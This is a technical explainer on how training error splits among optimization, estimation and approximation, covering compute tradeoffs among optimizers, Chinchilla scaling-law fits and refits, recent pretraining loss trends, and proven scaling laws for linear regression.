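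For the optimization error, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent gets close to an exact fit, with an empirical risk of order η². They assume that the set of exact fits separates the starting point from the region of small weights, so training must pass close to this set as weight decay pulls the parameters inwards. This is a very strong condition, because a set needs dimension at least D − 1 to divide a D-dimensional parameter space, just as it takes a surface rather than a curve to divide three-dimensional space. Fitting n outputs exactly imposes n equations, which for almost all labels leaves a set of dimension D − n, and this is less than D − 1 whenever n is greater than 1.

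Weight decay shrinks the prediction variation error. If multiplying the parameters of each block of layers by a constant approximately multiplies the block's output by a power of that constant, smaller weights also mean smaller differences in prediction within a cell. The bound on the variation has a floor, and each step multiplies the part above it by 1 − 2ηλ. The floor depends on how inexact the scaling is, how large the regularized loss was at the start of the period, and how large the gradient remains relative to λ. With η = λ = 0.01, halving the part above the floor takes about 3,500 steps.

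This suggests an explanation for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts well on new data only much later. The optimization error is already small, but the variation within the cells takes many more steps to decay. Wang and colleagues present this as a qualitative mechanism and do not predict when a particular network will start to generalize.

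## How should a fixed computing budget be divided among the three errors?

The bounds in the earlier sections assume that the network, the sample and the number of restarts can be as large as the proofs require. A real training run has a limited computing budget, so time spent reducing one error is not available for reducing the others. With random restarts, almost all of the budget goes to reducing the optimization error. Bottou and Bousquet's 2007 analysis suggests optimizing crudely instead and using the time saved for more data or a larger model.

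### When precise optimization stops paying

Bottou and Bousquet distinguish between small-scale learning, which is limited by the number of samples, and large-scale learning, which is limited by computing time. In a small-scale problem, one can minimize the empirical risk almost exactly, so only the size of the class remains to be chosen. In a large-scale problem, one must also choose the number of samples n and the optimization precision ρ, and time used on a larger class, more samples or greater precision leaves less for the other two.

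Suppose gradient descent lowers the empirical risk geometrically, so that reaching precision ρ on n samples takes time proportional to n · ln(1/ρ). The excess true risk over the best network in the class is at most 2G + ρ, and for simplicity we can take G = 1/√n. With 10,000 samples and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.03. Doubling the time lowers the bound to 0.0201 if we use the extra time to improve precision (ρ = 0.0001), but only to 0.0241 if we use it to train on twice as many samples. If we choose precision and then double the time again, improving precision further lowers the bound only from 0.0201 to 0.0200, while doubling the number of samples lowers it to 0.0142.

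### Four optimizers on the same problem

Bottou and Bousquet compare four methods for models that are linear in their parameters, with a smooth convex loss. Gradient descent uses all n samples at every step, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one. Each also has a second-order version, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the risk. This corrects for the risk curving more in some directions than in others. They assume that the inverse is known in advance, which favors the second-order methods.

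In the table, D is the number of parameters, κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, and ν measures the noise in single-sample gradients. The generalization error shrinks roughly like (D/n)^α, with α between 1/2 and 1. Constants are left out. The last two columns give the time for D = 100, κ = 10, ν = 12.5 and an excess error of ε = 0.001.

| Method | Time per step | Steps to precision ρ | Time to excess error ε | Example, α = 1 | Example, α = 1/2 |
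|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | nD | κ ln(1/ρ) | D²κ ln²(1/ε)/ε^(1/α) | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹² |
| Second-order gradient descent | D² + nD | ln ln(1/ρ) | D² ln(1/ε) ln ln(1/ε)/ε^(1/α) | 1 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| SGD | D | νκ²/ρ | Dνκ²/ε | 1 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10⁸ |
| Second-order SGD | D² | ν/ρ | D²ν/ε | 1 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10⁸ |

The fourth column follows from the two before it. An excess error of ε requires about n = D ln(1/ε)/ε^(1/α) samples, and making ρ much smaller than ε is pointless. Gradient descent then takes time nD · κ ln(1/ε), and substituting for n gives the entry in the first row.

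The relevant measure for learning is the time to reach ε, which for SGD does not depend on n. SGD and its second-order version are by far the worst of the four algorithms as optimizers. Improving ρ from 0.001 to 0.000001 takes gradient descent twice as many steps and SGD a thousand times as many, but learning never requires that precision.

One reason is that samples are redundant. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2018) gives the example of a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one. A full gradient then takes ten times as much computation and points in the same direction, while a step of SGD takes the same computation as before. The other reason is that if every step uses a fresh sample, the expected gradient is the gradient of the true risk. SGD then descends the true risk directly, which is why its computing time also doesn't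 depend on α. When the estimation rate is slow, the other methods need many more samples and must process all of them at every step.

SGD does not always have this advantage. For linear regression with independent noise of variance σ², ν equals 2σ²D, so the time for SGD also grows like D². The factor κ² can also make SGD slow. If κ rises from 10 to 100 in the example with α = 1, SGD takes about 10¹⁰ operations, a hundred times as many as second-order gradient descent. The table describes what happens as ε goes to zero for a fixed problem, and at any particular ε the constants may determine which method is faster.

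Stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG) combines the two kinds of gradient. It occasionally computes a full gradient and uses it to cancel most of the noise in the following steps. For strongly convex problems it converges geometrically, but m steps on n training examples require 2m + n gradient evaluations. With m = n, plain SGD could take three times as many steps in the same time. Babanezhad, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) point out in *Stop Wasting My Gradients* that this slowdown comes in the early iterations, when test error typically falls most. They therefore compute the "full" gradient on a small batch at first and enlarge the batch as training proceeds. They prove that this preserves the convergence rate if the batch grows quickly enough.

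None of this is a theorem about deep networks, whose empirical risk is not convex.

### The same division in language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69.

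In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted the losses of more than 400 models with the formula

loss(D, n) = E₀ + A/Dᵃ + B/nᵇ,

where n is now the number of training tokens. They motivate the three terms by a decomposition of the risk. E₀ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss of the best network with D parameters, so it corresponds to the approximation error. The third term is there because training sees only n tokens and takes only finitely many steps.

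E₀ is the noise floor, and the last term contains both the estimation and the optimization error, so the three terms do not correspond one-to-one to the three errors of the earlier sections. The fit cannot separate estimation error from optimization error because each model went through its data about once, which ties the number of steps to the number of tokens.

The formula is also less directly linked to the distance from the target than the network theorems in the earlier sections, which give proven upper bounds on an L2 distance. The loss above the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's, which corresponds to the squared L2 distance under squared error. By Pinsker's inequality, an excess of 0.16 means that the two sets of probabilities differ by at most 0.28 in total variation, averaged over contexts. But the formula summarizes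 measurements, and E₀ comes from extrapolating a curve to infinite size and data, so the excess is an estimate.

Training takes about 6Dn arithmetic operations. With that product fixed, the predicted loss is lowest when

a · A/Dᵃ = b · B/nᵇ.

At this point, making the model 1% larger lowers the second term by as much as the cut in data needed to stay within budget raises the third. The best D therefore grows in proportion to the computing budget raised to the power b/(a + b), and the best n in proportion to the budget raised to the power a/(a + b).

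Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with a slightly smaller computing budget. Their formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher, which was too large for its data.

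### The fit had an optimization error of its own

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the data points from a figure in the original paper, refitted the formula and got quite different constants. The last column shows the best division of Chinchilla's budget under each set of constants.

| Fit | E₀ | A | a | B | b | Parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
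| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 32 billion, 3.0 trillion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 | 73 billion, 1.3 trillion |

The published constants imply about 93 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself was trained on 20, which agrees with two other methods in the same paper. The new fit gives 18, which removes the contradiction. Besiroglu and colleagues also found the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow, because intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The original team traced the problem to the curve-fitting optimizer, which had stopped before converging.

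For Chinchilla, the estimated loss from limited data and training is 0.16 with the old constants and 0.08 with the new ones. Most of the difference is now included in E₀. Two sets of constants can therefore predict similar total losses in the range of the experiments even when their estimates of the loss from limited data and training differ by a factor of two.

With the new exponents, the loss above E₀ scales as the computing budget to the power −0.18 if the budget is always divided optimally. Halving this excess loss takes about 49 times as much computation.

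### What the constants depend on

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as a framework centered on dividing compute between model size and data. People still use them this way, but developers now also count the compute needed to run a model after training. According to the new fit, a model with 20 billion parameters matches the loss of the 73-billion model if it trains on 16 trillion tokens. Training then takes 3.3 times as much compute, but generating each token later takes about a quarter as much. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that leading models train on up to 100 times as many tokens as would be optimal if only training compute counted.

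The constants also hold only for the training method and kind of data used to fit them. Patel and Han trained small models with typical public recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and optimizers reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They used benchmark scores because the training data varied, and they warn that better data may matter less for large models. If the two gains multiply, a curve fitted in 2019 would overstate the computation needed in 2025 by a factor of about 44.

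In a larger example, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) fits a new curve to the company's own recipe and reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on private code with 48 times less computation. The paper measures loss in bits per byte, which removes the effect of how a model splits text into tokens. The loss still depends on the kind of text. Magic's largest run has a loss of 0.194 on code and 0.587 on mathematical reasoning, so a single E₀ cannot describe both.

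*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes these losses for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, and adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

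Steady growth in computation cannot produce such a bend if the formula's constants stay the same. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss above E₀ by 0.66, so each one removes less than the one before. If pretraining computation had tripled every year until 2026, it would then have had to grow about 2,400-fold a year to make the loss fall 7.1 times as fast.

But growth may not have been steady. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, with more computation and two years of accumulated research. This fits the observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer during this period and that the held-out text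 is small, though he doubts that the bend in the loss curve is an artifact.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation, which would help to show whether the old constants still hold. New models on the old curve would mean that they do and that OpenAI only used more computation, while new models below it would mean that the constants have changed. Even gw's explanation includes better methods as well as more computation, so it would be unwise to use constants from before 2026 to predict the loss of a 2027 model or to decide how large it should be.

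Pretraining also no longer uses the whole computing budget. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Techkoll's report on the same article, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models on capability measures but hardly changed their loss. The formula does not determine how much computation to reserve for reinforcement learning.

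### A scaling law with a proof

For linear regression, the separate terms are theorems. In *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, Lin and colleagues (2024) study a target that is a linear function of infinitely many input coordinates. The i-th coordinate has variance i^(−p) for some p > 1, and the target's coefficients are random and all of similar size. The model sees only D random combinations of the coordinates and learns by SGD in a single pass over n samples, with step sizes that shrink during training. Apart from a logarithmic factor in n, the expected overall error is of order

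D^(−(p−1)) + n^(−(p−1)/p),

and this is both an upper and a lower bound, up to constants. The noise floor comes on top if we measure true risk.

A simplified version, in which the model sees the first D coordinates directly, shows where the terms come from:

- The coordinates that the model leaves out contribute the sum of i^(−p) over i > D, which is about D^(−(p−1)).
- SGD learns a coordinate at a speed proportional to its variance, so after n steps it has learned roughly those with n · i^(−p) > 1. These are the first n^(1/p) coordinates. The rest contribute about n^(−(p−1)/p).
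- Each learned coordinate also picks up noise of order 1/n. For n^(1/p) coordinates, this adds up to n^(1/p)/n, which is n^(−(p−1)/p) again.

The last item explains why a larger model always helps in the fitted formula, even though the generalization bounds in the earlier sections grow with D. The noise depends on how many coordinates SGD has had time to learn, and adding parameters beyond n^(1/p) does not increase that number. With p = 2 and a million samples, SGD learns about 1,000 coordinates. Raising D from 1,000 to a million then lowers the first term from 0.001 to 0.000001 and leaves the second at 0.001. This does not increase the error, but it wastes nearly all of the extra computation.

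One pass over n samples takes about Dn operations for a model with D parameters, and the two terms balance at D = n^(1/p). For p = 2 and a budget of 10¹² operations, this gives 10,000 parameters and 100 million samples, with each term at 0.0001. In general, D should grow like the budget to the power 1/(p + 1) and n like the budget to the power p/(p + 1), so the number of samples should grow faster than the number of parameters.

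The theorem reproduces the form of the language-model formula, but not its numbers. Matching the refitted parameter exponent of 0.35 requires p = 1.35, which would give a data exponent of 0.26 instead of 0.37. Nothing suggests that a transformer trained on text should behave like this linear model in detail.

Both the theorem and the formula assume fresh data at every step. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, allow SGD to go through the same n samples repeatedly. They let the i-th coordinate contribute i^(−r) to the target's variance, with 1 < r < p, so the coordinates that SGD learns slowly matter more than before. After T steps, the error is of order

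D^(−(r−1)) + T^(−(r−1)/p),

again from above and below, as long as T is at most about n^(p/r). For p = 3, r = 2 and a million samples, one pass brings the second term to 0.01, and a thousand passes bring it to 0.001. Reaching 0.001 in one pass would take a billion fresh samples.

In this example, a repeated sample is as useful as a new one for a thousand passes. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines how many times larger a data set would have to be, in other linear problems, for a single pass to match K passes over the original. This factor is about K when K is small, but it levels off for large K at a value that grows with n. When the risk curves upwards in every direction, that value is only of order log n, so a learner with plenty of time and little data soon stops benefiting from further passes.
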